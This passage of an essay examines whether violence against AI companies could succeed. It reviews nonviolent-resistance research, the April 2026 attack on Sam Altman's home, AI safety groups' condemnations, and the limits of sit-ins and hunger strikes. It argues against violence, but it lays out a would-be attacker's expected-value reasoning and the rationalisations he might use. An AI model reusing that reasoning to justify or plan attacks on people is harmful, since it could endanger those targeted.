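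The figures can't be applied directly to AI. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, 2016), the slides for a talk by Chenoweth, explains that the project leaves out campaigns over single issues, such as civil rights or opposition to a war. People who want a ban on superintelligence are seeking a law, so their campaign is more like the ones left out. According to the slides, the project also doesn't claim that nonviolence is morally better.

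The violent campaigns resemble a lone attack even less. Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success of nonviolence?* (2025) quotes a critic who says that "violent" in this research means something close to war, with a threshold of 1,000 battle casualties that the researchers later lowered to 25. The 26% figure is the success rate of armed movements, many with thousands of fighters, so a plotter can't treat it as his own chance of success. A movement can also win without having been right to use violence.

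Studies of terrorism are somewhat closer to his situation. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups and found that they had achieved 7% of their policy goals. Scholars disagree about how to count partial successes, and these groups had different goals from his, such as gaining territory or making foreign troops withdraw. Still, the groups had members, money and years to try again, and by Abrahms's count they rarely succeeded.

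### How strong that evidence is

Researchers have criticised Chenoweth and Stephan's work more heavily in recent years. The difference between the 53% and 26% success rates doesn't by itself show that nonviolence causes success, because people may take up arms mainly against governments that are harder to defeat. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Stephan therefore used statistical models to compare campaigns in similar circumstances.

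Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran all eight main models and got the same estimates. But in three of them the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant, although the printed table marked it as highly significant. According to a footnote in the book, the marks referred to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together.

This is defensible because, if nonviolence works by attracting more people, comparing campaigns of equal size removes its supposed advantage. Convergence, a left-wing magazine, makes the same observation as a criticism, saying that success in these data depends on the size of the movement. Either way, the research gives no reason to expect someone acting alone to succeed, since he has no movement behind him.

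Dworschak is also concerned that the data may leave out failures. Historians usually notice a war even if the rebels lose, but a failed peaceful campaign may go unrecorded. He cites Fabrice Lehoucq, who identified 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that some campaigns were missing but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for including a campaign. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main finding.

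The simple difference in success rates is much harder to erase. If 53 out of 100 nonviolent campaigns succeeded, it would take about 104 unrecorded failures to bring the rate down to 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan ran a similar test and found that nonviolent campaigns still succeeded more often. Dworschak objects that such tests ignore every other difference between the campaigns. Missing cases therefore probably don't explain the large gap in the raw figures, but the models can't establish how much of it is due to nonviolence.

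Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reported that some of the book's results were wrong as printed and that others changed under small, reasonable adjustments to the models. They say the data don't support a strong advantage for nonviolence in all circumstances, but that they haven't shown that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026 and a working paper in August, which Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". Other researchers still find an advantage. A study led by Ilker Kalin found that successful nonviolent movements also tend to win sooner, according to Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026).

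Yudkowsky's phrase "say the numbers" is therefore too confident. None of these critics claims to have shown that violence works better, and the argument that no person or company is indispensable doesn't depend on this dispute. But his claim that violence loses public support needs its own evidence, preferably from protests in democracies.

### Riots and violent fringes

Michael Dickens's *Do Protests Work?* (2025) reviews only those studies of protests that come close to an experiment. Rain keeps people at home, so most of these studies compare places where it happened to rain on the day of a protest with places where it didn't. If the two later vote differently, the protest is a likely cause. Using this method, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that violent protests in the United States in the 1960s turned voters against the protesters' cause. Psyche's *Most protests fail. What are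 activists doing right when they win?* reports that violent protests in 1968 increased support for Republicans who promised law and order.

Dickens rates Wasow's study as medium quality, and it is the only study of its kind on violent protest in his review. The method can also go wrong. In a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, rain about a month before they began seemed to predict the election result nearly as well as rain during them, so Dickens left that study out of his combined estimate. He discloses that he had donated to a group that organises protests against AI development, and says he would advise against violence whatever the studies showed.

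*Does Violent Protest Backfire?* suggests how the backlash might work. In the study, 800 people responded to an account of a violent confrontation. They thought a group that used violence was less reasonable, so they identified with it and supported it less. They also supported the group's opponents more, which in the case of AI would presumably mean the companies.

These results concern the group that uses violence. An attacker might hope that the public would blame only him, and that peaceful campaigners would be unharmed or even benefit. A reader of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argued that radical environmental groups had done little harm to the mainstream movement. There is some experimental evidence that moderates can benefit. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that when part of a movement used radical tactics, people became more supportive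 of a moderate group in the same movement, apparently because it looked less extreme by comparison.

Evidence from real campaigns is less favourable to the attacker. PeaceWorker's *People Are in the Streets Protesting Donald Trump* concludes that violent fringes don't generally help peaceful campaigns, and that campaigns that win with one usually win despite it. A 2015 study by Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that armed fringes had no clear direct effect on success, but movements with them tended to attract fewer participants. Participants in the 2022 experiments were also told clearly which group was which. Outside an experiment, few people could tell one organisation concerned about AI from another, and companies that oppose regulation would have little reason to explain the difference.

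Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023), however, argue in *Violence, What is It Good for?* that repeated waves of riots can make protesters more likely to succeed by exhausting a government's resources and its will to resist. If they are right, this effect also depends on many people acting over a long period, so one person can't reproduce it.

### Eighty per cent, and the reply

One reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay had reviewed this research a few months earlier. He was 90% confident that peaceful protest works and 80% confident that violent protest doesn't. He put the chance that violent protest backfires at 40%, and said there was no good direct evidence on movements that mix the two. He thought the research should apply fairly well to the April attack, because he saw it as more like a protest than an uprising.

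Another reader thought 80% was too high for such a weak body of research. The reviewer answered that one study with perfect methods and a result just under the usual threshold for significance should shift the odds by about five to one. That would take him from 50% to roughly 80%, but he admitted he wasn't sure how much to deduct for flawed methods.

His numbers leave a 20% chance that violent protest helps, a 40% chance that it harms the cause and a 40% chance that it does neither. If the average benefit when it helps is g and the average damage when it harms is h, the expected effect is

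0.2g − 0.4h,

which is negative whenever h is more than half of g. That makes violence look like a bad choice for a movement, even before counting the people it hurts. But the result depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Someone who convinced himself that the benefit would be three times the damage would get a positive answer from the same percentages.

A critic replied that the research is biased because hardly anyone wants to write a paper concluding that violent protest works, and no reviewer wants to approve one. This probably overstates the problem, since Onursal and colleagues wrote almost exactly that paper, and there is now a small literature criticising Chenoweth and Stephan. But a weaker version of the claim is plausible. If researchers are even somewhat more reluctant to publish results favourable to violence, the published studies will make violence look less effective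 than it is.

The same critic also objected that many experiments test how people react to a group described as violent, but a violent group that succeeds can frighten people out of calling it violent. This could happen under a militia that controls a town, but it seems much less likely after an isolated attack in a country with a free press.

### Delay and hidden successes

Some readers thought Yudkowsky dismissed delay too quickly. One, who was defending local laws and campaigns, argued that if people are working on a treaty or on making AI safe, a few extra months could help them finish, and small delays might add up. Another answered that some local efforts build a coalition that can later win a global agreement, while political violence makes such a coalition harder to build.

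The value of a delay depends on what people can do with it. Suppose lawful campaigning has a 10% chance of producing an effective worldwide ban in the next five years, or about two percentage points a year. A three-month delay would then add half a point. If public anger at the attack reduced the 10% to 9%, the loss would be twice the gain from the delay. A longer delay or a milder reaction could reverse the result, so Yudkowsky's claim that delay is worthless is stronger than his argument needs. He only has to show that violence would lose more time and support than it gained, which is likely but not certain.

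Another reader objected that history may hide violence that succeeded. Peaceful revolutionaries are proud of their methods, while violent ones who win can justify what they did or leave it out of the official account. Governments also have an interest in teaching people that violence fails. The reader cited the American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union, but both revolutions are widely remembered as violent. A second reader replied that Yudkowsky had limited his claim mainly to countries with functioning police, which excludes both cases.

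The objection is stronger for small acts whose influence nobody traced. But if historians have overlooked small acts that succeeded, they have surely overlooked many that failed, so a plotter can't tell from the gap in the record which were more common. The same reader mentioned that former members of the Weathermen, an American militant group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, had gone on to good university jobs. Someone replied that the members' later success doesn't show that the group got what it wanted.

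The reader who raised hidden successes also offered what he considered a better argument against violence. Even when a violent movement wins, power tends to go to the people who are best at violence, and they may want a very different world from the one its founders wanted.

### How the two arguments differ

The argument that violence would not work depends on facts that could change. Yudkowsky's claim that everyone in AI is replaceable describes a crowded and wealthy industry in 2026. It would be less convincing if the industry shrank or if progress came to depend on a few people with rare knowledge. Public opinion could also shift so that a movement would lose less support through violence than it does now. A person who objects to violence only because it fails would have to keep checking whether these things had happened.

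He would also have to do the checking himself, with whatever biases drew him to violence. If he wants to find that violence works, he can find plenty of support in the research. He can cite Dworschak against Chenoweth and Stephan, attribute the reviewer's 20% figure to publication bias and raise it, and assume that a delay would be long and the backlash short. None of these moves is absurd, so he would find it hard to notice where he went wrong.

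Someone following the injunction leaves the plan alone even after doing all this and concluding that it would work. When someone on Twitter asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it worked, he said no and linked to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. So he still holds the older position, and uses it to answer people who ask him to suppose that violence would work.

The evidence that violence tends to fail also supports the injunction, since conclusions in favour of violence would be right far more often if private attacks regularly prevented disasters. The injunction also covers cases where the evidence doesn't settle whether violence would work. The reviewer's 20% is too large to ignore for someone who decides only by expected results.

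In 2026, Yudkowsky put the argument that violence would not work ahead of the moral one, because a moral reply would not convince some readers. That order also makes sense for a frightened young reader who believes he has thought more clearly than everyone else. He may hear advice to distrust his reasoning as an insult or an evasion, but he might listen to someone who shares his fear and explains why violence would fail.

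Another reader described a drawback of arguing that violence would not work. Most people expect to hear simply that terrorism is wrong, and a long argument about whether it works may make them wonder what the speaker would do if the argument came out the other way. The reader was uneasy about this, and wasn't confident they could prove that ordinary morality still holds in the most extreme situations. Other people in AI safety told the reader that attempted murder was wrong for all the usual reasons, but that saying so would not persuade anyone already considering it.

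Officials and company staff who meet campaigners may also wonder whether they will stay nonviolent. A campaigner who rules out violence because he expects it to fail may change his mind if the evidence changes. Someone who relied mainly on Chenoweth and Stephan's figures would have had reason to reconsider in the spring of 2026, when the corrections and the new critique appeared, and again in August, when the two researchers defended their findings. Someone who keeps the injunction would have had no reason to reconsider, whichever side was right.

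## What AI safety figures and groups have said against violence

AI safety groups have repeatedly condemned violence, but they seldom use Yudkowsky's argument that people should distrust the reasoning that leads them to it. That argument was more prominent in a dispute among his readers fifteen years before the attack on Sam Altman's home.

### An early dispute on LessWrong

In 2011 a LessWrong member opened a thread called *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*, after the heroine of the *Terminator* films, who tries to prevent the rise of murderous machines. The poster reasoned that an uncaring AI is probably easier to build than a friendly one, so whoever skips the safety work will probably finish first. The poster could see only one solution, called it "morally abhorrent" and asked for a better one. After angry replies, the poster removed most of the text and said the question was hypothetical.

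One commenter answered with the theory of corrupted hardware. The commenter wrote that countless people have thought they had to kill some nonviolent person to save the world, and that there is no evidence any of them was right. The Norwegian ferry case suggests that this claim is a little too strong. The commenter also argued that some asteroid will eventually hit the Earth unless people deflect it, so everyone who ignores the danger plays a small part in letting the world end. Yet hardly anyone concludes that it would be right to kill people who oppose spending on asteroid defence. Another reader objected that the asteroid is a very distant danger. That is true, but the urgency of a danger doesn't determine whether a killing would help.

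A third participant, the thread's most persistent defender of exceptions, disliked Yudkowsky's maxim that a bad argument should get a counterargument and never a bullet. This person imagined a popular speaker who was winning support for atrocities against slaves, and thought it would be right to assassinate him. But when the discussion returned to AI, the participant didn't claim to be qualified to make such a decision, and would at most have alerted the authorities and competent researchers.

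Readers especially praised a comment, which they credited to Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on risks from AI, arguing that in any realistic situation someone who committed such a crime would almost certainly worsen humanity's prospects for a small and unlikely gain. Shulman didn't expect careful consequentialists to make that mistake, but he feared giving "encouragement and direction to mentally unstable people who don't think things through". Another commenter said that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already reported at least two death threats from people who had read the warnings of the Singularity Institute, the earlier name of Yudkowsky's organisation.

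Several participants wanted the thread deleted for this reason. Others answered that the idea would keep coming back, and that the good arguments against it were now in a thread nobody would find. One of them asked what would happen if somebody killed because he had never seen those arguments, and warned that the public might also blame those who had frightened people about AI without distancing themselves from extreme measures.

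Both sides had a point, because they were imagining different readers. A person who can follow an argument may give up a bad plan after reading a good reply to it, but an unstable person may remember only that serious people were discussing the plan.

### The rules of PauseAI and Stop AI

Campaigning groups have to tell their members how to behave. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a halt to the development of the most dangerous AI systems. Its protesters pledge to be nonviolent, to obey the law and to report anyone who breaks the pledge. In its code for protesters, PauseAI argues on practical grounds that violence is the quickest way to undermine its message and endanger its cause. Under the heading "Action over doom", the code also commits protesters to talking about workable solutions. A separate code for all of PauseAI's events and online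 forums forbids threats, including threats made by sharing someone's private information. The penalties run from an informal reminder to a permanent ban and a report to the authorities.

Stop AI grew out of a disagreement over how far such rules should go. Two people involved in PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told *Fortune* that she "kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. The group accepts some lawbreaking but says it has always been nonviolent.

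In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Goldman writes that he had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of Stop AI's leaders during an internal dispute, in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026, and he hasn't publicly answered these accusations. Stop AI says it removed both founders from the group in 2025 and that its present leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence in what they do and say.

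If the reports are accurate, a founder of a group came to doubt its central rule, nonviolence, and the rule survived because his colleagues kept to it. Nobody has published his reasons. The group's protests had not stopped OpenAI, which would be a reason to abandon the rule for anyone who had followed it only because they expected it to work.

### The attack of 10 April 2026 and the court case

Someone attacked Altman's home in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026, damaging a gate but hurting nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters the same morning, and authorities say he had threatened to kill people there. State prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Gold (2026), in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*, also lists federal charges of attempting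 to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*.

Investigators say he was carrying a document that referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and contained threats against the heads of AI companies. Authorities quote a sentence from it in which the writer reasons that, if he is going to urge others to kill, he must lead by example and show that he is sincere. Like the people who taunt AI safety campaigners for being peaceful, the writer assumed that violence is how a person proves he believes something. An attack may show how strongly the attacker holds a belief, but it is not evidence that the belief is true or that the attack would help.

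His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently developed mental health problems, for which they had been trying to get him effective treatment. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was autistic and had been in an acute mental health crisis. She called the case "a property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to please a billionaire. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that this was a targeted attack and that she would have brought the same charges if the victim had been an ordinary San Franciscan. The defendant pleaded not guilty on 5 May. According to the Associated Press (2026), Ward told reporters outside the court that he had publicly supported peaceful ways of dealing with the danger from AI.

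The two sides also argued over the medical evidence. A prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, according to Courthouse News. Ward answered that she had handed over what she intended to use, and that her client had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator* that police were trying in June to identify a woman who might have helped him with the attack.

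At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time. The court heard that his diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, which is treatment instead of a trial, but the defence was not seeking it at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, ABC7 San Francisco (2026) reported. In California, a judge decides at this hearing whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

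The defence has reason to emphasise psychosis, which could reduce the defendant's responsibility, and the prosecution has reason to emphasise a written plan, which would help to prove intent. Both could be true, because people with severe delusions can still plan. If Ward is right about the psychosis, the case is a poor test of arguments against violence, which are meant for people who can weigh reasons.

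### The reasons that organisations gave

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, responded the same day. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), he called the attack despicable and indefensible and said that violence and intimidation have no place in the debate about AI. PauseAI, whose largest single funder is the institute, condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* and said that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family.

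Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. An article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted him as saying that violence is wrong "regardless of what cause someone believes they're serving". Stop AI restated its commitment to nonviolence. Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that violence would not work.

The table sorts these responses, and the earlier ones, by the reasons they contain.

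| Who | Violence is wrong | It harms the cause | It would not work | One's own reasoning can't be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenters in *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| PauseAI, code for protesters | – | yes | – | – |
| PauseAI, statement on the attack | yes | – | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute | yes | – | – | – |
| Stop AI, in Goldman | – | – | – | – |
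| Kairos, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | yes | – | – | – |
| Yudkowsky | in passing | yes | main reason | in a reply on Twitter |

None of the four organisations told people to distrust their own reasoning. Among those who responded to the attack, only Yudkowsky has done so, in the Twitter reply that linked to his 2008 essay. Stop AI's row is empty because the group said it was nonviolent without saying why. Among the others, Covarrubias came closest when he said that people can misread arguments about very high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and that preventing this takes constant effort. But he was warning about what other people might conclude, whereas Yudkowsky's rule is for someone who has already reached that conclusion.

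The organisations had good reasons to leave it out. They were speaking to Altman's family, reporters and officials, who wanted to hear that the attack was wrong. "Our reasoning might lead us to violence, so we have a rule against following it" would have sounded alarming on the day of an attack. Critics could also have asked why anyone should trust the same people's reasoning about extinction. That question has an answer, but it is too long for a press statement.

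### What the groups did about the accused

Both campaigning groups had already encountered the accused online. He joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says that none explicitly called for violence, but that moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He attended no events and had no role in the group. After the attack, PauseAI banned him and a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban. Colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised investigators might need the messages.

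Stop AI's contact with him was shorter. The group says that several months before the attack, he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" It says someone told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again.

The answer was right for the forum, where a plotter might have found others who shared his mistake. But the ban on such talk also cut off someone who may have needed to talk. A moderator could keep the ban and still ask him privately why he wanted to know. PauseAI's code names a safeguarding contact members can report worrying behaviour to, and allows the group to act without a person's consent if there is a risk of serious harm. Volunteers would find it hard to decide when to use these powers, since a newcomer who wanted to know the rules could have asked the same question.

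PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements, more people would be isolated and desperate, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly told Fortune that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but the accused man's case is weak evidence either way, because he had found two such groups and, by their accounts, stayed at the edge of both. Nobody can count the people who joined a protest and dropped a violent idea, because they leave no court record.

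### Whether warnings of extinction lead to violence

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should take a serious look at what they had "helped incite". Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* argues that the attacker's identity matters less than the ideas that made the attack seem reasonable to him. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made the most careful version of the charge, telling Fortune that Elmore never advocates violence but raises the stakes. She thinks talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. She regards the alarm at OpenAI's offices in November 2025 as an earlier warning sign.

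Weiss-Blatt is probably right that frightening forecasts make it more likely that someone will carry out an attack. Shulman had the same worry in 2011, and Weiss-Blatt's description of followers in search of a purpose fits the research on the quest for significance. But a very large audience has heard these forecasts and almost none of them have attacked anyone, so the forecasts alone can't explain an attack. Krishnan makes a stronger claim by using the word "incite". In American law, speech counts as incitement only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed, and nobody has shown that any AI safety group did this.

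Anger about AI also has other sources. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone attacked the home of an Indianapolis council member who had backed a new data centre. The council member found a note opposing data centres, though police had not announced a suspect or a motive. Researchers at Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres. Residents who oppose data centres mostly complain about noise and electricity bills, so these disputes would continue even if every AI safety group stopped mentioning extinction.

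The charge also applies to people Krishnan may not have meant to accuse. As several people pointed out to him, the heads of AI companies have also said that the technology could end in disaster. In 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After the attack on his home, he wrote that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but also that he empathised with anti-technology sentiments. If a sincere warning makes the speaker responsible for whatever a listener does, Altman shares responsibility for that attack, which seems absurd.

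Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, objects to grouping people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaigning groups, and that ignoring their concerns can make matters worse. He told Fortune that the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machines. If he is right, discrediting peaceful campaigners could increase the danger their critics worry about. One historical case can't establish this, and governments that listen to a movement after an attack may also teach people that attacks get attention.

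A public warning leaves other people free to check it and reject it, and the speaker can withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. This is a better defence of warnings than a calculation of the lives they might save. If warnings lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, they would save 8,000 expected lives, far more than a rare attack would take. But nobody has measured that figure either, and the plotter relies on the same kind of calculation.

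Speakers can still reduce the danger without hiding what they believe. They can avoid overstating their certainty, avoid calling named people murderers, and tell frightened listeners what they can legally do. Covarrubias roughly agrees, since he rejects the blame but accepts that AI safety groups must work to prevent radicalisation.

### Whether a consistent believer would have to agree with the attacker

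In *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, a LessWrong member accepted that Yudkowsky doesn't advocate violence, but thought it seemed to be "the logical conclusion" of his worldview. The first person to answer called the taboo correct and said that strong arguments support it from many angles. After the attack, a reader discussing the essay *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence* on another forum said that anyone who really believed Yudkowsky would be taking direct action instead of posting online.

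Another reader asked whether this applied only to AI. Some scientists think that an accident in gain-of-function research could kill millions of people, yet hardly anyone tells them that they must become terrorists or admit that they don't mean it. The inference from believing in such a danger to committing violence needs two more premises, that an attack would reduce the danger and that a believer should act on his own estimate, and Yudkowsky rejects both.

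Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with the inference that Yudkowsky called deranged, that the forecast must be false because it leads to violence. Suppose someone gives the forecast a 10% chance of being true, and the probability that it provokes an attack is q whether it is true or false. After an attack, the chance that the forecast is true is

(0.1 × q) / (0.1 × q + 0.9 × q) = 10%.

The attack doesn't make the forecast of extinction less likely to be true, because a false forecast frightens people as much as a true one. An attack would be evidence against the forecast only if attacks were more likely when the forecast is false. This could happen if false alarms mostly attracted people who reason badly, and then a wave of attacks by typical believers would count against the forecast. A single attack is very little evidence because of the unilateralist's curse: in a large group, one unusual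 member may act even when almost everyone else thinks it is wrong.

### Whether condemnation can reach someone who distrusts the condemners

A person considering an attack has probably decided that the established groups are too timid. He expects them to condemn violence and assumes they do so to protect their reputations and funding. He is partly right, because a group that secretly approved of an attack would condemn it too. A public statement therefore gives a suspicious reader little evidence of what the group thinks. The group's actions before any attack are better evidence. Elmore lost two committed activists by insisting on lawful protest, and she gained no obvious publicity from it at the time.

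The arguments against violence differ in how much trust they require. For a man who is considering violence and trusts nobody else, "violence is wrong" contains nothing he can check, and he has already decided that his case is different. The argument that violence would not work suits him better because he can examine it without believing that the speaker is honest. He can also check the argument for an injunction against trusting one's own reasoning toward drastic acts, but accepting it would require him to stop trusting himself as well. He is more likely to accept it while he is merely frightened than after he has a plan, which is a reason for groups to teach the injunction to new members. PauseAI's codes of conduct don't mention it.

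Condemnation may do more good through other people. A friend of someone planning violence may have read it, recognise the reasoning, and object or call for help. If research on the quest for significance is right, what an attacker expects his own side to think of him also matters. The writer of the document in the San Francisco case apparently wanted others to read it, since authorities say it urged them to act. A man who hopes fellow believers will honour him has less to gain if all the people he admires have already said they would be ashamed of him. The effect is limited because he can still imagine future admirers.

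These statements would do little for someone in acute psychosis, which Ward says her client was suffering from. Someone in that state needs treatment, which his parents say they had been trying to get for him.

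## Which acts the injunction covers, and its exceptions

Stop AI rejects violence, but its members break the law by blocking the doors of AI companies, and other campaigners have held hunger strikes outside these companies. Yudkowsky's examples of murder and bank robbery don't settle whether people drawn to a sit-in or a hunger strike should also distrust their own reasoning. That depends on why the reasoning behind murder or robbery is suspect, and how far those reasons apply to milder acts.

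### Five features that call for distrust

Harm to other people matters most, because they suffer for a judgement they had no part in, whereas someone who risks only his own money or health bears the consequences himself. The mistake is worse if nobody can undo it. Secrecy excludes the people most likely to find the error in time. If the person stands to gain power or money, his judgement is subject to the bias that Yudkowsky calls corrupted hardware. And if nobody else can stop the act before it does damage, the unilateralist's curse applies, and the decision tends to fall to whoever is most mistaken.

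Secrecy usually prevents an outside check, but not always. Detectives may hide a search from the suspect after a judge has approved it. An act can also be public and unchecked, as when a dictator announces a massacre on television and nobody is able to stop him.

Reasoning becomes suspect when several of these features occur together, especially when an act harms others and no outsider can check it. One feature alone is not enough. A surgeon makes irreversible changes to other people's bodies, but she has their consent and her colleagues are watching. A candidate for mayor wants power, but voters can refuse to give it to her.

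| Act | Harm to others | Hard to undo | Secret beforehand | Brings power or money | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assassination | yes | yes | yes | sometimes | nobody in time |
| Sabotage | likely | partly | yes | rarely | nobody in time |
| Fraud | yes | partly | yes | yes | auditors, often too late |
| Open sit-in, accepting arrest | slight | no | no | little | police, then a court |
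| Hunger strike | mostly to oneself | possibly | no | little | doctors and friends |

Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because assassination is the clearest case even though an assassin may gain no power. Sabotage varies most. A saboteur may intend to damage only equipment, but because he works in secret, he can't ask who will be nearby or what else depends on that equipment.

### Stop AI's blockades

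On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained shut the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. The group had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. One protester reasoned that nobody should build a smarter-than-human system without proof that it would stay safe forever, and that nobody had such proof. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reported that police told the group they could continue on a public pavement a few feet away, but prosecutors said the protesters refused to move.

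One of them, former college professor Wynd Kaufmyn, went on trial in 2026. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about AI, testified as an expert witness. The jury still found her guilty on all four counts, including trespassing and unlawful assembly. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed one count, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She received 14 days in jail and expected to serve seven. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

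The district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". This is close to Yudkowsky's maxim, but it applies better to chaining the door than to sitting in front of it, because a locked door could trap people in an emergency, while protesters on a doorstep can get up. Someone who wants to stay near the bottom of the table therefore has a reason not to chain the door.

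Stop AI members blocked another entrance on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, by sitting in front of the company's doors. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and issued citations. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that Guido Reichstadter, one of the two founders Stop AI says it removed in 2025, spoke through a megaphone and called the protest a first step towards mass action. Earlier that day, former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers had held a separate rally there to call for regulation, and none of them were arrested.

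### What a jury can and can't correct

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change laws or policies. A person who breaks the law this way lets other people judge her reasoning. She can explain herself in court to jurors who may never have heard the case for AI risk. Police can end a sit-in within hours, and if it was a mistake, some employees have lost part of a working day. A plotter, by contrast, has to keep other people from judging the plan or stopping it.

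But the verdict comes after the act, so it can't prevent a mistake as a veto could. Jurors also decide only whether the protester broke the law, not whether AI will kill everyone, which is the question that matters most to her. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jurors in Kaufmyn's case weren't persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law.

The protester doesn't have to agree with the verdict either. Kaufmyn said it had made her "disappointed in humans" and that she wasn't the one who should be in jail. She may be right, since juries have convicted people whom later generations admired. But if she would have taken an acquittal as proof that she was right, and takes her conviction as proof that the public is wrong, the trial can limit her actions without correcting her beliefs.

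Accepting punishment shows that a protester is sincere, not that they are right. Open protest can also keep failing, and a person who has already made one exception to the law may then look for a larger one. Stop AI guards against this with a separate rule against violence. A mistaken sit-in does little damage, which is probably a better defence of sit-ins than the trial.

### The hunger strikes

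On 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) sees a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. If advocates follow something like the injunction, we would expect such a gap, and it doesn't show that they are insincere.

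Callender opposes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes eight conditions, any one of which would end his strike. Anthropic could meet one on its own by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on its products. Another would require it to stop all AI research and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. He would also stop if he found a better use for his time, or if his health fell below limits he had set.

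Setting those limits in advance is sensible, for the same reason that a traveller should decide when to leave before he gets absorbed in his email. But a doctor would be a better judge than the hunger striker of whether he had reached them. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, fainted during a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office and stopped on the advice of two doctors, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025).

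Reichstadter had begun a hunger strike outside Anthropic a few days before Trazzi's, writing, "We are in an emergency. Let us act as if this emergency is real." He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that neither company responded. The appeal to an emergency has the same gap as the taunt that sincere believers would be violent, because people can't work out which act would reduce a danger from its size alone.

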